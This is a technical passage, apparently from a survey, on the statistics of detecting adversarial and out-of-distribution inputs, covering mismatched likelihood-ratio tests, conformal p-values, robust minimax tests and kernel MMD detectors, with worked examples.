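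No distribution with variance 1 has a Fisher information below 1. Park, Serpedin and Qaraqe (2012), in *Gaussian Assumption*, prove this by comparing *f*′/*f* with its Gaussian counterpart, −*x*. With one feature of mean 0, the average squared difference between them is

E[(*f*′(*x*)/*f*(*x*) + *x*)²] = *J* − 2 + 1 = *J* − 1

The −2 comes from integrating 2*x* *f*′(*x*) by parts, and the +1 is the variance. The average of a square cannot be negative, so *J* is at least 1, with equality only for the Gaussian. Park and colleagues extend the result to correlated noise and use it to argue that the Gaussian is the conservative assumption when estimating an unknown quantity.

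The same reasoning supports averaging in detection only if the defender uses the correct covariance, has many features to combine and faces a common shift. The earlier two-cluster example, where the Gaussian score had no power, meets only the first condition.

### Error exponents under mismatch

A more general theory than the 100-feature example describes how quickly errors become rare as the defender collects more observations. Suppose the defender sees *n* independent observations, each taking one of a finite number of values. Either all are clean and come from a distribution *P*₀, or all are attacked and come from *P*₁. With a suitable threshold, the false-alarm rate falls roughly as e^(−*nE*₀) and the probability of missing the attack falls roughly as e^(−*nE*₁). *E*₀ and *E*₁ are called error exponents, and a larger exponent means that the corresponding error becomes rare faster.

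They depend on the relative entropy, a measure of how far a distribution *Q* is from another distribution *P*:

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = ∑ *Q*(*x*) ln(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*))

The relative entropy *D*(*Q*‖*P*) is zero only when *Q* and *P* are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that *n* observations from *P* have proportions close to *Q* is roughly e^(−*nD*(*Q*‖*P*)). An error occurs when the observed proportions fall on the wrong side of the test's boundary, and most of the probability of an error comes from the proportions on that side with the smallest relative entropy from *P*.

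Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use this to analyse a likelihood-ratio test built on an assumed pair *P̂*₀ and *P̂*₁. The test flags observed proportions *Q* when

*D*(*Q*‖*P̂*₀) − *D*(*Q*‖*P̂*₁) ≥ γ

where γ is the threshold. The false-alarm exponent is the smallest *D*(*Q*‖*P*₀) among the proportions that the test flags, and the miss exponent is the smallest *D*(*Q*‖*P*₁) among those it passes. The assumed pair sets the boundary, but the true pair determines how often the data cross it.

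The Stein regime is the version closest to a calibrated detector. The defender fixes the false-alarm rate, for example at 5%, and tries to make the miss rate fall as fast as possible. With the correct pair of distributions, the best exponent for the miss rate is *D*(*P*₀‖*P*₁). With the wrong pair, the defender still has to set the threshold near the average score of truly clean data, which puts *P*₀ on the boundary of the region that passes as clean. The passing proportions nearest to *P*₁ can then be no further from it than *P*₀ is, so the exponent is at most *D*(*P*₀‖*P*₁) and may be lower.

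Suppose a meter reports "low", "normal" or "high". Clean readings are equally likely to be any of the three, and under attack the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The defender has the right clean distribution but assumes attack probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Each value's assumed probability is double the one before, so the score is equivalent to the number of high readings minus the number of low ones. The best possible miss exponent is

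*D*(*P*₀‖*P*₁) = −⅓(ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 + ln 1.8) ≈ 0.145

while the mismatched test achieves

−ln(0.2 + 2√(0.2 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.113

In the long run, the mismatched detector needs about 28% more readings to reach the same miss rate.

### When mismatch costs nothing

Some wrong pairs give exactly the right ranking. An exponential tilt of *P*₀ towards *P*₁ is a distribution proportional to *P*₀(*x*)^(1−λ) *P*₁(*x*)^λ for some number λ. If the defender's *P̂*₀ and *P̂*₁ are tilts with λ equal to *a* and *b*, then

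ln *P̂*₁(*x*)/*P̂*₀(*x*) = (*b* − *a*) ln *P*₁(*x*)/*P*₀(*x*) + constant

As long as *b* is larger than *a*, the score is a positive multiple of the true log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that such a test achieves the optimal exponents with a suitable threshold. In the Gaussian example, every tilt is a Gaussian with variance 1 and a different mean, so a defender who expects a shift of 1 when the real one is 0.25 still averages the features and loses no detection power. In the meter example, the defender's assumed attack is not a tilt of the true pair, because it makes "normal" twice as likely as "low", while every tilt makes them equally likely.

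At the other extreme, mismatch can remove all power. Merhav (2026), in *Soft Covering via Hypothesis Testing*, considers a detector that looks for a transmission in noise. The sender transmits one codeword from a list the detector knows, over a channel that changes some of the symbols. The detector assumes the wrong model of this channel. If the output of the assumed channel does not depend on the codeword, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the score cannot distinguish a transmission from noise.

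Merhav also states that reversing the polarity does not reduce detection power. Reversed polarity means that the detector is built for a channel that flips most bits when the real channel flips few. The argument is that flipping every bit of a random list produces an equally likely list, but the received signal depends on the list actually used. With a single codeword, the detector would give higher scores to signals that differ from the codeword, and so would rank a real transmission as less suspicious than noise. The paper's own formula also gives zero as the highest code rate at which both exponents can be positive. The reversal would be harmless if the list contained the opposite of every codeword.

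### Why the first small error costs the most

A defender usually hopes that the surrogate is close to the truth without knowing how it differs. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2020), in *Error Exponents of Mismatched Likelihood Ratio Testing*, therefore look for the worst true distribution within a small relative-entropy ball, which contains every *P*₀ with *D*(*P̂*₀‖*P*₀) ≤ *r*. They keep the assumed test and its threshold fixed. (A minimax robust test would instead be designed for the worst case in advance.) For small *r*, the worst false-alarm exponent is approximately

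*E*₀ − √(θ*r*), with θ = 2 Var(*Q*\*(*X*)/*P̂*₀(*X*))

where *Q*\* is the point on the boundary nearest to *P̂*₀ and the variance is over *X* drawn from *P̂*₀. A similar formula holds for the miss exponent when the attack distribution is uncertain.

The example in the 2021 paper uses observations that are 0 or 1. The defender assumes that 10% of clean observations and 80% of attacked ones are 1. With γ = 0, the test raises an alarm when at least 42% of the observations are 1, and both exponents are 0.347. θ is 2 × 0.32²/0.09, or about 2.27. The paper prints 1.136 because it omits the factor of 2 in its own formula. The table gives the exact worst case for three sizes of ball.

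| Radius *r* | Worst true share of 1s in clean data | False-alarm exponent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.347 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.4% | 0.332 | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | 11.4% | 0.302 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 14.8% | 0.215 | 0.132 |

Each tenfold increase in *r* multiplies the loss by only about three, so the loss per unit of *r* is greatest when *r* is tiny. This happens because, when the true share of 1s differs from 10% by a small amount *d*, the relative entropy is about *d*²/0.18 but the exponent falls by about 3.55*d*. Halving *d* therefore halves the loss but divides *r* by four. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas conclude that the test is very sensitive to mismatch because the slope of the loss against *r* is infinite at *r* = 0, although its slope against *d* is finite.

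The loss still matters in practice. Sampling error alone will put a defender's estimate of the share of 1s from 500 clean observations off by a relative entropy of about 0.001 on average. If the error is in the harmful direction, a test on 50 observations will raise about ten times as many false alarms as intended. Raising the threshold increases the false-alarm exponent but also makes that exponent more sensitive to mismatch.

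The fixed threshold, rather than a bad ranking, causes this steep loss. All distributions on 0 and 1 are tilts of one another, so in this example a defender who recalibrates the threshold recovers the best possible test. With more than two values, recalibration leaves some loss, but for small errors that loss is roughly proportional to *r* rather than to its square root. In the meter example, halving the error in the log-likelihood ratio cuts the loss in the miss exponent from 0.031 to 0.010. Once the threshold is right, a test therefore loses little power if its score is slightly wrong, though it can still lose nearly all of it if the score is badly wrong.

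Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also compare mismatch with tampering. They consider an adversary who can move the observed proportions by a relative entropy of up to *r* before they reach the detector, which has the correct pair of distributions. In the 0-or-1 example, tampering lowers the false-alarm exponent by about 1.31√*r*, compared with 1.51√*r* for mismatch. They prove that, to this order of approximation, tampering never does more harm than mismatch at equal *r*. The result does not establish whether real attacks do more harm than real modelling errors, because *r* can differ between the two.

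### When the defender does not know the attack

A likelihood-ratio test requires the distribution of adversarial inputs, *P*₁, which defenders rarely know. Hoeffding's test, like an anomaly detector that models only clean data, requires only the clean distribution, *P*₀. It flags a sample when the KL divergence *D*(*Q*‖*P*₀) between its observed proportions *Q* and *P*₀ is too large. It achieves the optimal error exponents for every *P*₁, so knowledge of the attack seems unnecessary.

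Comparing exponents alone misses a loss of power that grows with the number of possible values, *k*. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2022), in *Universal Neyman-Pearson Classification with a Known Hypothesis*, note that Hoeffding's false-alarm rate behaves like *n*^((*k*−3)/2) e^(−*nE*₀), up to a constant, while that of the likelihood-ratio test behaves like *n*^(−1/2) e^(−*nE*₀). For *k* = 10, the ratio grows as *n*⁴. Holding the false-alarm rate fixed then requires a higher threshold, which reduces power. The Mahalanobis distance had a similar loss when it caught 12% of attacks instead of 80%. Hoeffding's test is also at least as sensitive to an error in the clean distribution as a likelihood-ratio test with the same false-alarm exponent.

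The 2022 paper proposes a compromise test for a defender who knows *P*₀ and has a sample of attacked observations. The test estimates *P*₁ from the sample and adjusts its threshold to keep the intended false-alarm exponent for any sample. If there are enough attacked observations relative to the number being tested, it matches the likelihood-ratio test in both exponents and in the *n*^(−1/2) factors. With too few, it does not reach the optimal miss exponent. The guarantee also requires future attacks to follow the same distribution as the sample, and an attacker can violate this assumption by changing method.

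### Estimating the attack from the input

Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, estimate the attack from the input itself in order to classify attacked inputs correctly rather than flag them. They assume that each class *k* has a known mean μₖ, that the noise is Gaussian with equal variance and no correlation across features, and that the attacker can change each feature by at most ε. They treat the attack as a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not what the defender wants to learn.

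The generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT) finds the most likely attack under each class and then chooses the class that best explains the input. For Gaussian noise, the test first computes the difference *u* between each feature and its mean under a given class. The attack could account for up to ε of this difference, so the test reduces |*u*| by ε, or to zero if |*u*| is smaller than ε. It then squares what is left, adds up the results over all features and picks the class with the smallest total. With ε = 1, a difference of 2.5 contributes 1.5² and a difference of 0.8 contributes nothing.

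For two classes with means μ and −μ, the minimax rule from earlier work has the lowest error under the worst attack. It ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than ε, because the attacker could reverse the sign of that mean. The GLRT keeps those features, which helps when the attack is weaker than expected. Puranik and colleagues illustrate this with 2 features of mean 1.1 and 18 of mean 0.9, a noise variance of 1, and ε = 1, so a full attack moves every feature by 1 towards the other class. The error rates below follow from their formulas, with a central-limit approximation for the GLRT.

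| Rule | Error with no attack | Error under full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 0.002% | 63% |
| GLRT | about 0.1% | about 62% |
| Minimax | 6% | 44% |

The GLRT is much better than the minimax rule when there is no attack, but under the full attack it does worse than guessing. Puranik and colleagues describe the GLRT's performance as approaching the minimax rule's as the number of features grows, but this also requires low noise. In this example, the 18 weaker features favour the wrong class on average under the full attack, so adding more features in the same proportions would make the GLRT worse and the minimax rule better. When the noise is low, the weaker features contribute almost nothing and the stronger ones determine the result.

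The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not guarantee that the GLRT is optimal, because the lemma applies to two fully specified distributions and the GLRT estimates one unknown. The argument for the GLRT is this asymptotic comparison, which depends on the known means, the Gaussian noise and the limit ε. If the noise were Laplace, maximising the likelihood would replace the squares with absolute values, so a defender who kept the squares would again be using the wrong score.

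## What can be guaranteed without assuming a parametric form?

A threshold taken from a calibration set gives the right false-alarm rate whatever the shape of the clean distribution, as the two-cluster example showed. The proof is short and also shows how many clean examples the defender needs.

### Conformal p-values

Suppose the defender has *n* calibration scores and computes the score *s*(*x*) of a new input. Its conformal p-value is

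*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

The detector flags the input if its p-value *p*(*x*) is at most the intended false-alarm rate *A*. If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the input's score, *p*(*x*) is 3/100, so the detector flags the input when *A* is 5% but not when *A* is 1%.

The proof assumes only that the *n* + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, so the scores of a clean input and the calibration set are too, if the defender fixed the score formula using other data. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank. The p-value is at most *A* only if the new score is among the ⌊*A*(*n* + 1)⌋ largest, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This has probability ⌊*A*(*n* + 1)⌋/(*n* + 1), which is never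 more than *A*. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they cannot make false alarms more likely.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the clean distribution. In the earlier example with two heavy-tailed features, the chi-squared threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate flagged 1.3% of clean inputs. With the same Mahalanobis score and 9,999 calibration examples, the conformal rule flags 0.1% of clean inputs on average.

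With *n* calibration examples, the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). A false-alarm rate of 0.01% therefore requires at least 9,999 examples. With 5,000, a detector set to that rate would never flag an input.

### The calibration set in hand

The proof averages over two random draws, the new input and the calibration set, but a defender usually has only one calibration set and keeps using it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds on average across many defenders with different calibration sets, and that a defender with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as they use it.

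The size of this risk does not depend on the clean distribution either. Let ℓ = ⌊*A*(*n* + 1)⌋. The detector flags inputs that score above the ℓ-th largest calibration score, so its real false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that score above that threshold. If scores are continuous, the share of clean inputs that score higher than a randomly chosen clean input is uniform between 0 and 1. The real false-alarm rate is therefore the ℓ-th smallest of *n* uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Its mean is ℓ/(*n* + 1), and its standard deviation is roughly 1/√(*nA*) times the mean.

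For an intended rate of 0.01%, the beta distribution gives these figures:

| Calibration examples | Chance that the real rate is more than double | Rate that 5% of calibration sets exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 13.5% | 0.030% |
| 99,999 | 0.5% | 0.016% |
| 999,999 | practically zero | 0.012% |

A defender can seek a guarantee that holds with high probability for a particular calibration set. The simplest rule flags only inputs that score above every calibration example. With *n* calibration examples, the real false-alarm rate exceeds *r* with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so about 23,000 examples give 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%. The average rate would be about 0.004%, below that limit, so the detector loses some power.

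Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to be valid at every threshold at once, with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. By the same formula, an alarm at the 0.01% level needs about 46,000 examples. The adjustment is designed to add little to small p-values. With 1,000 examples, the standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound would add about 0.039 to every p-value, so the detector could never raise an alarm at the 1% level.

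### Several scores and many inputs

Conformal p-values put different scores on the same scale, which makes it possible to combine them. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute a p-value for each of *K* scores and sort them from smallest to largest. They flag the input if, for any *i*, the *i*-th smallest is at most

*iA* / (*KC*), with *C* = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)

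The sum in *C* allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate with that set is at most *A* with a chosen probability. Together, these corrections make the test considerably stricter. With five scores, ε = 1 and *A* = 10%, a single small p-value triggers an alarm only if it is below 0.44%.

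Magesh and colleagues combined 11 scores from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 calibration images. They tested the combination on four unfamiliar datasets but not on attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in these datasets, while the Mahalanobis distance from one late layer detected 82.8% to 91.0%.

In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) convert each p-value into the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with that probability. Each converted score is then Gaussian for clean inputs by construction. To combine the scores, they model them as independent, although they do not expect this to be true. The combined score therefore relies on a Gaussian assumption again, but they base their false-alarm guarantee on a validation sample.

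Testing many inputs against one calibration set makes their p-values dependent, because an unlucky set affects all of them. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that when both sets are large and there are three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a Fisher test intended to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71.7%. They also derive a correction.

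The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure avoids this weakness by limiting the expected share of flagged inputs that are clean, which was 50 out of 58 in the opening example. To keep that share at or below 10% among 1,000 queries, the procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1*k*/1,000, and flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. Flagging 10 inputs requires p-values of 0.001 or less, and so at least 999 calibration examples, while flagging a single input requires at least 9,999.

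### Valid false alarms, no promise of power

All these guarantees concern clean inputs. A detector that assigns random scores still has valid conformal p-values, but its power equals its false-alarm rate. The calibrated detector in the two-cluster example caught no attacks.

Magesh and colleagues state that no one can guarantee power without some prior information about the possible alternatives. They illustrate this with two independent scores that follow standard Gaussians for clean inputs. If an attack raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, the sum has the same distribution as for clean inputs. Suppose each score shifts by 2 and the false-alarm rate is 5%. A test on the sum detects 88% of attacks that raise both scores but only 5% of those that move them in opposite directions. Testing the scores separately, with their thresholds for this example, detects 78% of the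 first kind and 52% of the second.

A better score cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each of which takes a rare value in 1% of clean inputs, and an attack forces one feature to its rare value. A defender who knows which feature the attack uses can flag that value and catch every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the attack is equally likely to use any of the 100 features, the likelihood ratio equals the number of rare values in the input, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best test flags the inputs with the most rare values. Clean inputs have one on average and attacked inputs have about two, so this test catches only 4.4% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. No detector that uses one input at a time can have higher average power over these 100 attacks at that rate, however much clean data is available.

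Some conformal methods offer a guarantee for attacked inputs, but an attack can break it. In conformal prediction, a classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested such sets on network traffic. Calibrating on traffic altered in the same random way as the test traffic restores the guarantee, because the two are exchangeable again. But an attacker who could query the model's score lowered the share of sets containing the right label by up to 19 percentage points. Li then restricted the score to features that the attacker could not affect, even indirectly. None of 180 attack attempts changed those features, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points.

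### Contaminated and outdated calibration data

A calibration set may itself contain attacked inputs. If they make up 3% of the set and all score higher than the clean ones, a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean inputs flags only about 2.1%, because the attacked inputs take up most of the top 5%. If they make up 10%, the threshold falls in the middle of the attacked scores, and the detector misses half of such attacks. Low-scoring attacked inputs matter much less, since 3% of them would raise the false-alarm rate only to about 5.2%.

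The clean data can also change after calibration. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19.4% on new clean data. Setting the thresholds on held-out clean data from the new source lowered the rate to 10.0%.

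One possible remedy is to update the detector from incoming data, but those data are unlabelled. Some detectors keep a bank of examples classified as unfamiliar, add the most unusual new inputs to it, and score later inputs partly by how closely they resemble the bank. Even when every input in a run is clean, the detector adds the most unusual ones. It then scores similar clean inputs as more suspicious and adds more of them.

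Balachandran models this with a single number ρ, the share of the bank that is there by mistake. The chance that the next addition is a mistake is close to *a* + *b*ρ, where *a* is the rate of mistakes with an uncontaminated bank and *b* measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. The share settles where it reproduces itself, at

ρ = *a*/(1 − *b*)

or at 1 if this is larger. The measured *b* was between 0.929 and 0.959. With *b* = 0.95, an initial mistake rate of 1% grows to 20%, and one of 5% fills the whole bank with clean examples. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the bank was clean, and the average AUC was 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates.

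The feedback stops if the detector judges additions to its bank only against a fixed set of clean examples. Balachandran proves that this limits the rate of mistaken additions even if an attacker chooses the contaminated inputs, provided the clean inputs remain exchangeable with the fixed set. In the experiments, mistaken additions never made up more than 11.1% of the bank. The safeguard prevented harm, but the updates did not improve detection.

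The defender can also correct the threshold instead of the bank. If at most a share *u* of recent inputs is contaminated, the defender can set the threshold so that only a share *A*(1 − *u*) of all recent inputs exceeds it. Clean inputs make up at least 1 − *u* of the total, so even if they caused every alarm, their false-alarm rate would be at most *A*. Balachandran's method uses this rule with a margin for sampling error, and it needs no labels. With a target of 10%, false alarms averaged 4.2%, and the detector kept a median of 67% of the power it would have had with the ideal threshold.

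Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a change in clean data can look exactly like an attack. Suppose a share π of inputs is attacked and their scores are distributed like the top *A* of clean scores. The defender sees more high scores than before, but the same would happen if there were no attack and the clean scores had shifted upwards. A rule that must hold false alarms to *A* in the second case can flag only a share *A* of all inputs. In the first case, the top region contains a share π + *A*(1 − π), so the power is at most

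*A* / (π + *A*(1 − π))

For *A* = 10% and π = 5%, the limit is 69%, while a defender who knew the clean distribution would catch every attack. For *A* = π = 1%, the limit is about 50%.

### Tests designed for the worst distribution

To guarantee power as well, a defender has to assume limits on what attacked inputs can look like. A minimax robust test assumes that the clean and attacked distributions each belong to a known set, and minimises the largest error over all pairs from the two sets. The safe threshold *p*/*A* for control systems comes from applying the same idea to false alarms alone, over all distributions with a given mean and covariance.

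Peter Huber developed the classic version in the 1960s. As *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) describes it, the defender has two nominal densities, *p*₀ and *p*₁, and assumes that a share ε of each distribution could be anything. This gives two sets of possible distributions. Huber's test uses the likelihood ratio of the least favourable distributions, which are the hardest pair to tell apart, taking one from each set. That ratio is proportional to *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) between a lower and an upper limit and constant beyond them.

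Suppose clean values are Gaussian with mean 0 and attacked values with mean 1, both with variance 1, and ε is 5%. The least favourable densities must each integrate to 1, which puts the cut-offs at −0.45 and 1.45. A value of 10 therefore counts as no stronger evidence of an attack than a value of 1.45. This protects the test against a few extreme values, but the defender still has to supply the two nominal densities. The observed data can't simply replace them, because a distribution concentrated on the observed examples gives no likelihood ratio anywhere else.

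Xie and colleagues instead build the sets around the data using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Each set contains every distribution within distance θ of the distribution of observed examples, including distributions that put probability between those examples. The method needs samples of both clean and attacked inputs.

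The simplest case has one clean example at 0, one attacked example at 10, and a radius of 1 for both. Moving a tenth of the probability from 0 to 10 uses up the radius. The least favourable clean distribution therefore puts 0.9 at 0 and 0.1 at 10, and the least favourable attacked distribution puts 0.1 at 0 and 0.9 at 10. For this pair, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 0.2.

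A randomised test achieves this limit. It flags a value *x* between 0 and 10 with probability *x*/10, never flags values below 0, and always flags values above 10. A clean distribution within the radius has an average distance from 0 of at most 1, so its false-alarm rate is at most 10%, and the same argument bounds the miss rate. A fixed cut-off at 5 does worse, because moving a fifth of the probability to the cut-off requires an average shift of only 1 but produces a 20% error rate.

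With more examples, Xie and colleagues find the least favourable pair by solving a convex optimisation problem. They prove that the pair can always be placed on the observed examples, which keeps the problem finite. The solution defines the test only at those examples, so they extend it to new inputs by smoothing.

The radius determines whether the guarantee is useful. In the example, a radius of 5 would make the two least favourable distributions identical, so no test could beat guessing. A radius that is too small may leave the true distributions out of the sets. Xie and colleagues choose a radius large enough for the sets to contain some pair whose best test is also the best test for the true distributions. Their bound on this radius shrinks like *n*^(−1/*d*) with *n* examples and *d* features. With 2 features, a hundred times as much data cuts the bound to a tenth. With 50 features, halving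 it would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as much data. The method therefore suits a handful of features better than the hundreds in a network layer. Its power guarantee also fails if an attacker switches to a method that produces a distribution outside the assumed set.

### Comparing batches with a kernel

The kernel tests for batches described earlier are based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²) is a common choice, and despite its name it does not assume Gaussian data. If *X* and *X*′ are independent clean inputs, and *Y* and *Y*′ come from the source of the batch, then

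MMD² = E[*k*(*X*, *X*′)] + E[*k*(*Y*, *Y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*X*, *Y*)]

This is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between groups. For the Gaussian kernel and other characteristic kernels, it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

The threshold comes from a permutation test, which pools the clean reference inputs with the batch, repeatedly reassigns them to the two groups at random, and recomputes the MMD each time. If the batch is clean, every assignment is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate is correct for the same reason that conformal p-values are valid.

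With a finite batch, the power depends heavily on the kernel. Suppose half the clean values are at −3 and half at 3, and all the attacked values are at 0. The squared MMD is 1.48 with a bandwidth σ of 1, but less than a millionth with a bandwidth of 100. With such a wide kernel, it depends almost entirely on the difference in means, which is zero here.

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this dependence to explain why the early kernel tests of Grosse and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner missed attacks. Those tests applied a Gaussian kernel to pixels without tuning its bandwidth. Gao and colleagues measure similarity mainly by features from a late layer of the classifier, where attacked and clean images differ most. They multiply this by a kernel on the images themselves, so that the MMD is still zero only when the distributions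 are equal.

They then choose the kernel's parameters for power. For groups of *n* inputs, the power is approximately

Φ(√*n* MMD²/σ₁ − *r*/(√*n* σ₁))

where *r* is the threshold and σ₁ measures how much the estimated MMD varies under attack. For large *n* the first term dominates, so they maximise MMD²/σ₁. They do this on one part of the batch and run the test on the rest, because tuning and testing on the same inputs would produce too many false alarms.

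Gao and colleagues' last change is to replace the permutation test, which assumes independent inputs, because an attacker may send several altered versions of one image. They use the wild bootstrap instead, which multiplies the terms of the MMD by random weights that are correlated from one input to the next. They demonstrate the problem on attacked images, but it matters for false alarms if clean inputs are dependent, as successive video frames are.

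In batches of 500 images, with pixels changed by at most 8/255 of their range, this test had the highest power of the tests compared for all six attacks. Two other versions, one of them based on Mahalanobis distances, had false-alarm rates far above the intended 5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to features that are too sensitive to small changes. But a permutation test is valid for any features computed the same way for both groups, so it is more likely that the two groups were treated differently, for example if one of them was used to fit the features.

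Gao and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, and the test detected both. The first only minimised the test's measure of difference, yet 89% of its images fooled the classifier. The second minimised that measure while also trying to fool the classifier, and 61% of its images succeeded, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. However, both adaptive attacks targeted a fixed kernel, while the defender tuned the kernel afresh on each batch. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can do no better, but they did not test an attacker who anticipates the tuning.

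### What to do with a flagged batch

Discarding a flagged batch also discards its clean inputs. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) instead passes the batch through a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial changes, and then classifies the result. Batches below the threshold go straight to the classifier. *DDAD* trains the kernel and the denoiser on images from one attack and tests on others, using batches of 100. The table compares its classification accuracy with that of the rival defence that did best under attack. The attacker knows the whole defence and can change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

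| Images and classifier | Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | DDAD | 94.2% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Best rival | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DDAD | 78.6% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Best rival | 70.7% | 42.2% |

These figures describe the detector and denoiser together, so they do not measure the detector's power alone. Zhang and colleagues choose thresholds of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet from validation results, instead of setting them for a stated false-alarm rate. Accuracy also falls from over 90% to about 80% as the share of attacked images in a batch rises from zero to about 30%, because the detector often passes the whole batch as clean.

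Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why an adaptive attacker should find such detectors hard to beat. They prove that a two-class classifier's error rate on attacked inputs is at most its error rate on clean inputs plus the L¹ distance between the two input distributions (the integral of the absolute difference between their densities). To raise the error rate from 6% to 50%, an attacker must therefore create a distance of at least 0.44, a difference that a detector can look for. But the bound applies to the average error. An attacker who needs only one success can hide one altered image among 99 clean ones and barely change the distribution of the batch.

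### Detecting a change in spread

The MMD test of Gao and colleagues needs large batches, as the power figures from Zhou and colleagues showed earlier. In their experiments, attacked and clean batches often had similar MMD values even though the features of the attacked images were clearly more spread out. A test with a characteristic kernel would detect this difference given enough data, but a small batch may be insufficient.

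Their own test, USAD, therefore measures spread directly. Its first statistic compares the variance of the features in the two groups, as measured through a kernel:

*V* = E[*k*(*X*, *X*)] − E[*k*(*X*, *X*′)]

For a Gaussian kernel, *V* is 1 minus the average similarity between two different inputs. In the example with clean values at −3 and 3, *V* is about 0.5 for the clean values and 0 for the attacked values, which are all at 0. *V* alone would not detect an attack that shifts every feature vector by the same amount, because the distances within the group would not change.

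For the second statistic, USAD adds Gaussian noise to each input, measures the covariance of the resulting features, and compares these covariances between the groups. This statistic uses the same instability under noise as the test of Roth and colleagues. USAD combines the two statistics using weights that account for their correlation. It sets the threshold by a permutation test, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee.

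With batches of only 10 attacked images, each changed by up to 4/255, USAD detected nearly every batch, at least 24.8 percentage points more than the other tests. Zhou and colleagues also report that it withstands an adaptive attack.

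## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

The detection power reported for most detectors is an average over a fixed set of attacked inputs. It predicts how often the detector will catch new inputs made the same way, but an adaptive attacker can make inputs differently. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detection methods they examined by taking each detector into account.

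An adaptive attacker looks for an input that achieves the attack's goal and falls in the detector's acceptance region, the set of inputs it treats as clean. Calibration fixes the share of clean inputs that fall in this region but does not limit what else it contains. The surrogate distribution determines the region's shape, so if it assigns high probability where clean data do not occur, the detector will accept inputs unlike any clean data. The attacker needs only one accepted input that achieves the goal, so a detector that catches 99% of the attacks in a test collection can still be evaded.

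### The empty centre of a Gaussian

Even a Gaussian that fits perfectly leaves a gap of this kind when there are many features. In the earlier example of 1,024 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared distance from the mean averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags inputs whose squared distance is above about 1,100.

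Nearly all clean inputs therefore lie in a thin shell about 32 units from the mean. Fewer than one in 10⁴² has a squared distance below 512. But the mean has a squared distance of 0, the lowest possible score, so the test classifies it as the most normal point.

The density is highest at the mean, about 10²²² times as high as in the shell. But the probability of a region also depends on its volume, and there is so much more space 32 units out than near the centre that the shell holds almost all the probability. With only two features, clean inputs also fall near the centre, and 39% of them have a squared distance from it below half the average.

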